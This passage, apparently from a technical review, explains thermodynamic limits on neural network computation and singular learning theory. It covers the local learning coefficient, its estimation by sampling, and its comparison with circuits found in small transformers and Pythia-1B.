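(κ/2) Σ ‖xₙ − f(Wₙxₙ₋₁ + bₙ)‖²

where κ is the stiffness of the springs, xₙ holds the activations of layer n, and f is the nonlinear function. The energy is zero when every layer has exactly the value that the network's equations prescribe.

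Changing the input moves this zero-energy state. If the input changes slowly enough, the machine follows without releasing heat, so using the network takes no energy. Landauer's limit doesn't apply because the machine has only one resting state for each input, so it has no stored information to erase. Tkachenko proved that the machine's free energy is the same for every input and every setting of the weights.

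At a finite speed, friction makes the activations lag. The work needed is at least proportional to the squared distance they move divided by the time allowed. At the fastest speed at which the machine is still reliable, this is about kT for each unit in the widest layer.

Learning uses some energy no matter how slowly it proceeds. Training holds both the input and the correct output in place, which strains the springs, and the strain pushes on the weights. Different examples push in conflicting directions, so some of the weights' movement produces only heat. Training must also lower the loss by more than the weights' thermal jitter changes it, or the jitter will obscure what they have learned. Together these requirements take a few kT of energy per weight.

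Tkachenko simulated a small version, with 20 hidden units and 1,510 weights and biases, that classified handwritten digits. When the input changed slowly, the work came within 4% of the theoretical minimum. When the work fell below the thermal scale, accuracy dropped to chance.

The table gives rough estimates for large language models, in joules per token.

| | Today's hardware | Landauer limit for a 16-bit digital chip | Ideal analogue machine, slow | Ideal analogue machine, fastest usable speed |
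|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model with 65 billion parameters | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Training a model with 671 billion parameters | 0.1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁴ |

These figures are for an ideal machine that nobody has built. They leave out the energy needed to hold the learned weights in place, convert data and correct errors. The theory also doesn't cover attention, so it doesn't yet describe transformers.

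### A computer that turns noise into digits

Thermodynamic computers use thermal noise as part of the computation, whereas digital chips spend energy to overpower it. In the design that Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, simulated, each unit has a continuous value, such as a voltage. The energy of the whole system is

V = Σ (J₂xᵢ² + J₄xᵢ⁴) + Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The first sum keeps each unit's value from growing without limit, and its fourth-power term makes the unit respond nonlinearly. Training adjusts the biases bᵢ and the couplings Jᵢⱼ between units. The units drift towards lower energy while noise perturbs them.

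The simulated computer had 784 visible units, which displayed a 28-by-28 image, and 512 hidden units. For training, Whitelam imposed an image of a digit on the units and let it gradually dissolve into noise, with the couplings switched off. At each step, the training procedure calculated the probability that a computer with given couplings would make the reverse move, back towards the digit, and adjusted the couplings to increase it. With the trained couplings switched on, the computer then produced digit-like images from noise by itself. It had been trained on only three digits, and some of its images were inverted or blended several digits.

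The couplings between a hidden unit and the visible units form an image that shows which pixels the unit interacts with. Several of the 16 hidden units that Whitelam displayed had localised patterns resembling parts of digits, and some favoured certain strokes while suppressing others. These images are the same kind of evidence as a picture of a neuron's input weights in an ordinary network, and Whitelam did not test them by intervention.

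Training aims to make the reverse path as likely as possible, which Whitelam showed is equivalent to minimising the heat the computer releases along it. Lowering the loss therefore brings the process closer to reversible. This is a property of the training objective and doesn't explain why the hidden units came to favour strokes.

### Conductance and the functions a network can compute

*Thermodynamic Networks* (Lipka-Bartosik, Blasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that computes by settling into a steady flow. Its nodes are reservoirs of something conserved, such as electric charge or molecules, and its edges are channels between them. Each reservoir has a potential, like the voltage in a circuit. An experimenter fixes the potentials of the input nodes, waits until the flows into and out of every other node balance, and reads the potential of the output node.

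The functions such a network can compute depend on its channels' conductance, meaning how much the current changes when a potential changes. With constant conductance, the network can compute only linear functions. If the conductance varies but is never negative, the network can compute only monotonic functions, whose output never falls when an input rises. Training therefore cannot make it compute XOR, whose output must fall when the inputs change from (0, 1) to (1, 1).

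In some channels, a larger potential difference produces a smaller current beyond a certain point, a property called negative differential conductance. Suppose an input with potential x feeds an output with potential y through one channel, and the output leaks a current equal to y. If the channel's current equals the potential difference, x − y, the flows balance at y = x/2, so the output rises steadily with x. Suppose instead that the current equals the difference only up to 1, then falls by half a unit for each further unit of difference. The output now rises to 1 at x = 2, then falls to 0 at x = 3. If x is 0 when both XOR inputs are off, 1.5 when one is on and 3 when both are on, the output is 0, 0.75 and 0 respectively, so the circuit computes XOR.

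Lipka-Bartosik and colleagues simulated networks of quantum dots, tiny structures that pass electrons one at a time through an energy level. Raising the voltage can shift this level out of the range in which electrons flow, so the current falls, an effect called negative conductance. When they trained a network with two hidden nodes on XOR, most successful runs used only one channel with negative conductance. When they forbade such channels, training got stuck. A network with 30 hidden nodes classified 88% of 300 handwritten digits correctly, while linear and monotonic networks did substantially worse. Enzymes can play the same role as quantum dots, because too much of the starting chemical can block an enzyme and slow the reaction.

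One such channel is enough to break monotonicity. Lipka-Bartosik and colleagues also proved that networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function if they have enough hidden nodes and channels whose conductance can be set to any positive or negative value. They leave open whether negative conductance requires extra energy.

This result explains more about computation than an energy bound does. It identifies a physical property that every network of this type needs to compute XOR, and predicts that XOR will be impossible without it. Similarly, the output of an ordinary network can't fall when an input rises if all the weights are positive and the activation functions never decrease. The subtracting XOR network avoids this restriction by using negative weights. But the need for a negative weight or conductance somewhere doesn't determine where training will put it or how the hidden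 units will divide the computation.

### Heat as evidence about a solution

The heat a network releases depends heavily on the hardware and on how people operate it. In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent*, Whitelam trained a simulated thermodynamic computer to copy the activations of an ordinary digit classifier. The two had visibly similar activations and input weights, although the copy was less accurate (92% against 97%). The classifier would use about 5 × 10¹² kT per image on a digital chip and the thermodynamic computer an estimated 10⁵ kT, so two fairly similar solutions can differ in energy use by a factor of more than ten million.

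The same trained thermodynamic computer can produce different amounts of heat depending on how it is run. In *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, Whitelam (2026) simulated one that classified digits with 97% accuracy. Switching its couplings on gradually instead of all at once reduced the entropy it produced by more than a factor of ten, with almost no effect on accuracy.

Solutions with similar losses can release different amounts of heat. In *Online local learning for generative thermodynamic computing*, Wang and Deng (2026) trained five pairs of digit-generating computers like Whitelam's. In each pair, one computer updated its couplings at every time step and the other only at the end of each run. The losses were similar, but the computer that updated at every step released less heat in all five pairs, by 5.6% on average. This shows that the solutions differ, but not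 whether the computers generate digits in different ways.

For networks on digital chips, such differences would be practically impossible to see. Tkachenko estimates that the Landauer limit for using a large language model is about a hundred-millionth of the energy the hardware consumes, so two solutions could differ greatly in the minimum energy they require without noticeably changing the total. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) argues more generally that entropy production limits how efficiently a system can learn in a given time, but not which solutions it can eventually reach.

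Heat could sometimes distinguish two procedures on an ideal analogue machine. In the subtracting XOR network, changing the input from (−1, +1) to (+1, −1) changes the hidden activations from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the machine has to do work if the change is fast. In the adding network, both hidden activations stay at zero and nothing has to move. The reverse is true for a change from (−1, −1) to (+1, +1). The squared distance between the old and new activations, averaged over all input changes, is the same in both networks, so total heat would not distinguish them. An experimenter would have to measure the heat from particular changes and, as with the entropic penalty, would already need to know the candidate procedures.

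## Singular learning theory and the volume of equivalent solutions

In the two-weight network uwx, every pair of weights with uw = 4 computes the same function. Larger networks have many more sets of equivalent weights, because one layer can be scaled up while another is scaled down, and units can cancel each other out. Statisticians call such models singular. Classical statistics mostly assumes that enough data will determine every parameter, which never happens in a singular model. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the number of parameters with a measure based on the volume of weights that give nearly the same solution.

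### How fast the volume shrinks

Let K be the amount by which the loss exceeds its value at a trained solution, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings with K below ε. As ε gets smaller, this volume shrinks according to

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ

where c is a constant. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the exponent λ the local learning coefficient (LLC). In some cases the volume also contains a factor that grows with log(1/ε), as it does for K = u²v².

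If a model has two weights and excess loss K(u, v) = (u + v)², the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. The excess loss is below ε when u + v lies between −√ε and √ε. These points form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length depends only on the size of the neighbourhood, so its area is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2.

| Excess loss K | Low-loss region | λ | Area left when ε falls 100-fold |
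|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | disc | 1 | 1/100 |
| (u + v)² | strip | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| (u + v)⁴ | strip | 1/4 | about 1/3 |

In simple cases like these, a direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2 to λ, a direction in which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction in which it stays constant adds nothing. If the data determine all d weights of a model, λ is d/2. Each time ε is halved, specifying the region takes λ more bits, so a low λ means a simple solution, however many weights the network has.

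Lau and colleagues proved that smooth, reversible changes of variables leave the LLC unchanged, so rescaling the layers does not affect it. In the two-weight network, the loss (uw − 4)² curves about twice as sharply around (4, 1) as around (2, 2), but λ is 1/2 at both. SGD noise favours (2, 2), even though the two solutions have the same LLC.

Symmetries sometimes determine the LLC completely. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers networks with polynomial activation functions. At certain well-behaved solutions, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group. The two-weight network has one rescaling symmetry, so λ is again 1/2. Theorists also have exact values for deep linear networks, but only upper bounds for many other networks, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients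 of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

### Loss against volume

The LLC matters most for a Bayesian learner, which gives each weight setting a probability that depends on how well it explains the data. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. With n examples, settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum explain the data nearly as well as the best one, and their volume is proportional to n^(−λ). The posterior probability of the whole region is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is the loss at the solution. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

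F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability. Free energy trades off fit to the data against volume, much as it trades off energy against entropy in melting ice. The fit term grows faster with the amount of data than the volume term does, so a more accurate but more complex solution can become more probable than a simpler one once there are enough data.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 100.

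| Free energy with n examples | n = 10,000 | n = 48,600 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple solution | 1,092 | 4,968 | 10,115 |
| Complex solution | 1,721 | 4,967 | 9,151 |

The two solutions have equal free energy at about 48,600 examples. The switch between them, called a Bayesian phase transition, is abrupt because posterior probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. If we ignore the smaller terms in the formula, the simple solution is about 25,000 times more probable than the complex one at 48,000 examples, while the complex one is about 3,000 times more probable at 49,000.

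If two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian learner favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). With 1,000 examples and an LLC difference of 2, the odds in its favour are 1,000² to one, or a million to one. The LLC also predicts generalisation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the learner's expected error on new data, beyond the unavoidable part, as λ/n, where λ is the LLC and n is the number of examples.

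A low LLC doesn't identify which procedure a network uses, though. The adding and subtracting XOR networks have the same LLC on the XOR data, as well as the same effective entropy.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead sample weight settings near the trained ones and see how much the loss rises:

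estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

With 1,000 examples, n / log n is about 145. If the trained network has a loss of 0.100 and the samples average 0.169, the estimate is 10.

The formula works because the sampler visits settings with a probability that falls exponentially as their loss rises. If the probability is proportional to e^(−τK), where τ is a constant called the inverse temperature, the average of τK is 1/2 when K = u² and 1/4 when K = u⁴, for any τ. These are the same contributions as in the volume law.

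At each step, the usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), moves the weights down the gradient of a random batch, pulls them slightly back towards the trained solution, and adds random noise. The pull has to be weak enough for the samples to explore the region around the solution but, as *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) points out, strong enough to keep them away from neighbouring minima.

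Lau and colleagues found that the LLC estimates were accurate in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true LLC is known. They also trained ResNet18 on small photographs and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, even when the training losses were all close to zero. This is consistent with simpler solutions generalising better, although these settings could also have affected accuracy in other ways.

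SGLD has no guarantee of success on such problems, and *From Global to Local* (2025) describes its good results as an unexplained empirical finding. The estimate also magnifies errors in the loss. In the case with 1,000 examples, an error of 0.01 in the trained network's loss changes the estimate by about 1.4. The sampler's noise can also hide structure. When *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) added a bump to a flat surface on which the data lay, a wide bump started to affect the estimate at a height of about 0.1, while a narrow bump, which few data points touched, had to be about ten times as high.

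### Plateaus as stages of training

The free energy formula concerns a growing dataset, but researchers have mostly used the LLC to follow a network through training. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC at many points in the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with 3 million parameters. They treated plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries between stages and then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention heads.

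The curve had five stages. In the first, the model learned which tokens commonly follow which. In the second, it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "the cat" and later "the", the circuit predicts "cat". Heads that attend to the previous token appeared in the third stage, and heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it appeared in the fourth. Other training runs had similar stages.

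This result is useful because the LLC curve was computed without knowledge of induction circuits. However, Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after drawing the stage boundaries, and a model changes in many ways at once when it is learning quickly. The Bayesian account fits only partly. A transition driven by more data should lower the loss and raise the LLC, but the LLC fell during some stages.

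The evidence for the connection is better in very small networks. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study of small autoencoders by Chen and colleagues. In that study, both Bayesian inference and SGD switched rapidly between ways of encoding features, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at each switch.

### How components respond to data

One LLC for a whole network can't show which part has changed. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the same 3-million-parameter model again, measuring how each of its 16 attention heads responds to particular data. They call these measurements susceptibilities, after the physics term for how much a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a slight increase in how often a token appears in a given context.

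They sample settings of one head's weights, keeping the rest of the network fixed, and calculate

χ = −Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w))

where w* is the trained setting, L is the average loss and ℓ is the loss on the chosen token. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two quantities tend to rise together. Suppose one sampled setting raises the average loss by 0.1 and the token's loss by 0.3, and another raises them by 0.3 and 0.9. The second quantity then goes up by 0.2 and 0.6, the covariance is 0.02, and χ is −0.02. Damage to this head hurts predictions of this token more than most, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value, relative to the head's average, suggests that the head suppresses the token.

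Baker and colleagues calculated χ for 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, then looked for the patterns that accounted for most of the variation across heads. The main pattern was nearly the same in every head and separated the beginnings of words from the ends. It explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in all four models they trained from different starting weights. A third was partly related to closing brackets.

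The method found the induction circuit without using prior information about which heads belonged to it, but the relevant pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. Baker and colleagues could recognise the pattern because earlier work had already identified the circuit. In an unfamiliar model, it would be much harder to tell which small patterns matter.

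### Choosing data to choose a solution

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data will affect a network, researchers can run the calculation backwards. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, write the prediction as

dμ = χ dh

where dh is a small change in the data, dμ is the resulting change in measurements of the network's structure, and χ is now a table of susceptibilities. They choose the dμ they want and solve for the smallest dh that would produce it.

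They first tried to control the induction circuit by retraining the 3-million-parameter model with different weights on the tokens that the second pattern associated with the circuit. Ignoring these tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them two or four times made the heads form sooner, and models at the highest weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. The direction of the effect is unsurprising because these tokens were mostly repetitions, which an induction circuit predicts.

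A second experiment is more informative because it distinguishes between two algorithms. Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a string of round brackets was properly nested. The Nested rule checks exactly this, while the Equal-Count rule checks only whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Wang and Murfet excluded from the training data all strings on which the rules disagree, such as "())(". Both rules therefore fit the data perfectly, and testing a network on the excluded strings shows which one it has learned.

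Wang and Murfet estimated how each training example affects the LLC of networks that follow each rule. Some of the examples that most raised the LLC of Nested networks were correct strings with two extra closing brackets added at the end. Examples that most raised the LLC of Equal-Count networks had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but the running count of closing brackets was higher for most of the string. Both rules reject both kinds of string. Wang and Murfet then trained 100 new networks on each of three datasets.

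| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings of the first kind | 0.004 |
| More strings of the second kind | 0.497 |

An accuracy near 0 means the network learned Equal-Count, and an accuracy near 1 means it learned Nested. Strings of the first kind made every network learn Equal-Count. As intended, they also raised the local learning coefficient (LLC) of Nested and hardly changed that of Equal-Count.

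Strings of the second kind shifted the networks towards Nested. Wang and Murfet had designed them to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, but the strings lowered both LLCs, and lowered that of Nested more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a theory of small changes. The gap between the LLCs still moved in the right direction, so the experiment supports the use of LLCs better than it supports the formula for choosing data. The method also required existing networks that followed each rule, so it can't discover an unknown algorithm.

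### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested whether this geometry matches a circuit found by other means. They used Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model with 154 saved training checkpoints, and had it continue nested strings with four types of bracket.

The finished model predicted the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal too. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

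They identified the circuit without using geometry, by switching off each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLP blocks), restoring components until most of the behaviour returned, and tracing what each one passed on. The resulting circuit has 26 components in five stages. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Stage | Components | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP block and all eight heads of layer 0 | Encode the current bracket |
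| 2 | MLP blocks of layers 1–5 and three heads | Update the stack |
| 3 | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 | Read the type on top of the stack |
| 4 | MLP block of layer 11 | Turn the type into a closing bracket |
| 5 | MLP blocks of layers 13–15 | Shape the final prediction |

To test the second stage, they found 24 directions that encoded the contents of the stack and removed them from the outputs of that stage's components. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions left accuracy at 58.4–62.6%. Three directions in later components encoded the answer, and removing them lowered accuracy to 39.3%.

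When Ji and colleagues kept only the directions for the variables they had identified, the model retained 76% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one, so their account is good but incomplete. The last three MLP blocks worked against the correct answer, and removing the answer directions from any one of them raised accuracy by 2.5–2.8 points. Probes would have been misleading about when the skill developed, because with two bracket types they could already decode depth before training, with an R² of 0.86.

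### Where the geometry followed the circuit

For every component and checkpoint, Ji and colleagues changed only that component's weights and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For small changes, this distance grows quadratically, and the Fisher trace adds up how steeply it grows over all directions. They then compared the Fisher trace with the effect of setting the component's output to zero.

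When a component became more important from one checkpoint to the next, its weights usually became more tightly constrained. The rank correlation between these two changes, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, had a median of 0.51 across the 144 components and was positive for 97% of them.

Most of this was a trend across the whole model. The correlation was 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own history of importance with the median history of all components, and 0.26 when they used the history of another component chosen at random. Some of the relationship does seem to be specific to individual components, because 82% of them matched their own history better than they typically matched others'. But a rise in one component's Fisher trace gives little reason to conclude that this component, rather than the model in general, has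 become more important.

The Fisher trace adds up steepness, whereas λ is closer to a count of constrained directions. Ji and colleagues also calculated such a count, the measure of theirs that most resembles the LLC. Its changes were more specific to each component and had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in importance for the 118 components outside the circuit. The correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit, whose roles were known.

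For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its excess loss is ½s²(θ − 1)², where s is how strongly θ affects the output. Setting θ to zero raises the loss by 0.5 if s = 1 and by 50 if s = 10, but λ is 1/2 in both cases. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component grows in importance by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. Better sampling wouldn't remove this limitation, because λ itself doesn't reflect that strength.

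Another measure, the curvature when a component's whole output is scaled up or down, had a correlation of 0.97 with importance. This high correlation is partly to be expected, since scaling an output down slightly is a small version of setting it to zero.

Redundancy among heads caused a further mismatch. At one checkpoint, switching off all eight heads in layer 0 together reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, but the effects of switching them off one at a time added up to only 0.08. Over training, the sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the individual effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). Measuring the geometry of single components therefore misses backups, just as ablating them one at a time does.

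At the final checkpoint, ranking the 144 components by LLC estimate gave roughly the same order as ranking them by ablation, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, although that test had only 177 scored positions and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit there. When they perturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to the weights' typical size, the two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56. Practical LLC estimates evidently depend on how the weights are perturbed, even though the true LLC does not.

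### Samplers that leave the solution

Ji and colleagues also tested SGLD on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. With the reference software's standard settings, none of the 48 sampling runs ended in the region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. The weights typically moved by three to seven times their usual size. Many LLC estimates were negative, which a true LLC cannot be.

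In one full-model test with other settings, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, about as bad as guessing uniformly at random among all 50,304 tokens. A stronger pull towards the trained weights kept the samples near those weights, but it outweighed the loss so heavily that the samples reflected only the pull. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues rejected any sample that changed the predictions too much.

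These failures don't necessarily carry over to the 3-million-parameter model, where Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates with a sufficiently strong pull. But the failures raise doubts about estimates for large models made without checking how far the samples moved. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures the volume in which a network's behaviour stays similar. This method needs only a few samples and doesn't require the network to be at a minimum.

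### Whether the LLC adds to curvature

In principle, the LLC can distinguish between losses that curvature cannot. The losses u⁴ and 0 both have zero curvature at u = 0, but λ is 1/4 for the first and 0 for the second. Hoogland and colleagues also studied a second small transformer, which learned to fit linear relationships from examples in its input, and found that the LLC showed stage boundaries that standard measures of curvature did not.

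In Pythia-1B, by contrast, nearly all of the LLC estimate came from curvature as long as the samples stayed where predictions were preserved. The correction for fourth-power terms was typically about 0.03% of the total. At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates and the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997.

The count of constrained directions also did not converge as the inverse temperature increased. A larger inverse temperature makes the sampler sensitive to smaller rises in loss, so more directions count as constrained. Over much of the range Ji and colleagues examined, each tenfold increase roughly quadrupled the count, because the model had directions of every degree of steepness. The volume law holds as ε approaches zero, and the estimates for this model were far from that limit. An LLC reported for a large model therefore depends on the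 temperature as well as the solution.

Apart from curvature, the clearest link to the circuit was between pairs of components. A measure of how changing one component alters the network's response to another correlated at 0.14–0.16 with the extra effect of ablating both, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The link also appeared in three fresh batches of strings, but it is weak.

### Whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner

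The theory's central result is about the posterior, but SGD doesn't sample from it. SGD follows one path from one starting point and stops after a limited time. *Math for AI safety* cites work by Khan and Rue that derives SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. But *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that an earlier way of relating SGD to Bayesian inference assumes the loss is quadratic around its minima, which singular learning theory rejects.

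*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives a more direct argument. It shows that the noise in SGLD pulls the weights towards more singular regions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. This supports the idea that training favours more singular solutions, without assuming that training has reached the posterior. However, SGLD adds equal noise in every direction, unlike SGD.

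Wang and Murfet treat the link between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis and count their bracket experiment as evidence for it, because changing the LLCs changed which rule the networks learned. The same experiment suggests the link is only approximate. Both rules fit the original data perfectly, so even a modest difference in LLC should have led a Bayesian learner to choose the same rule almost every time. With SGD, some networks learned one rule and some learned the other, depending partly on their random starting weights.
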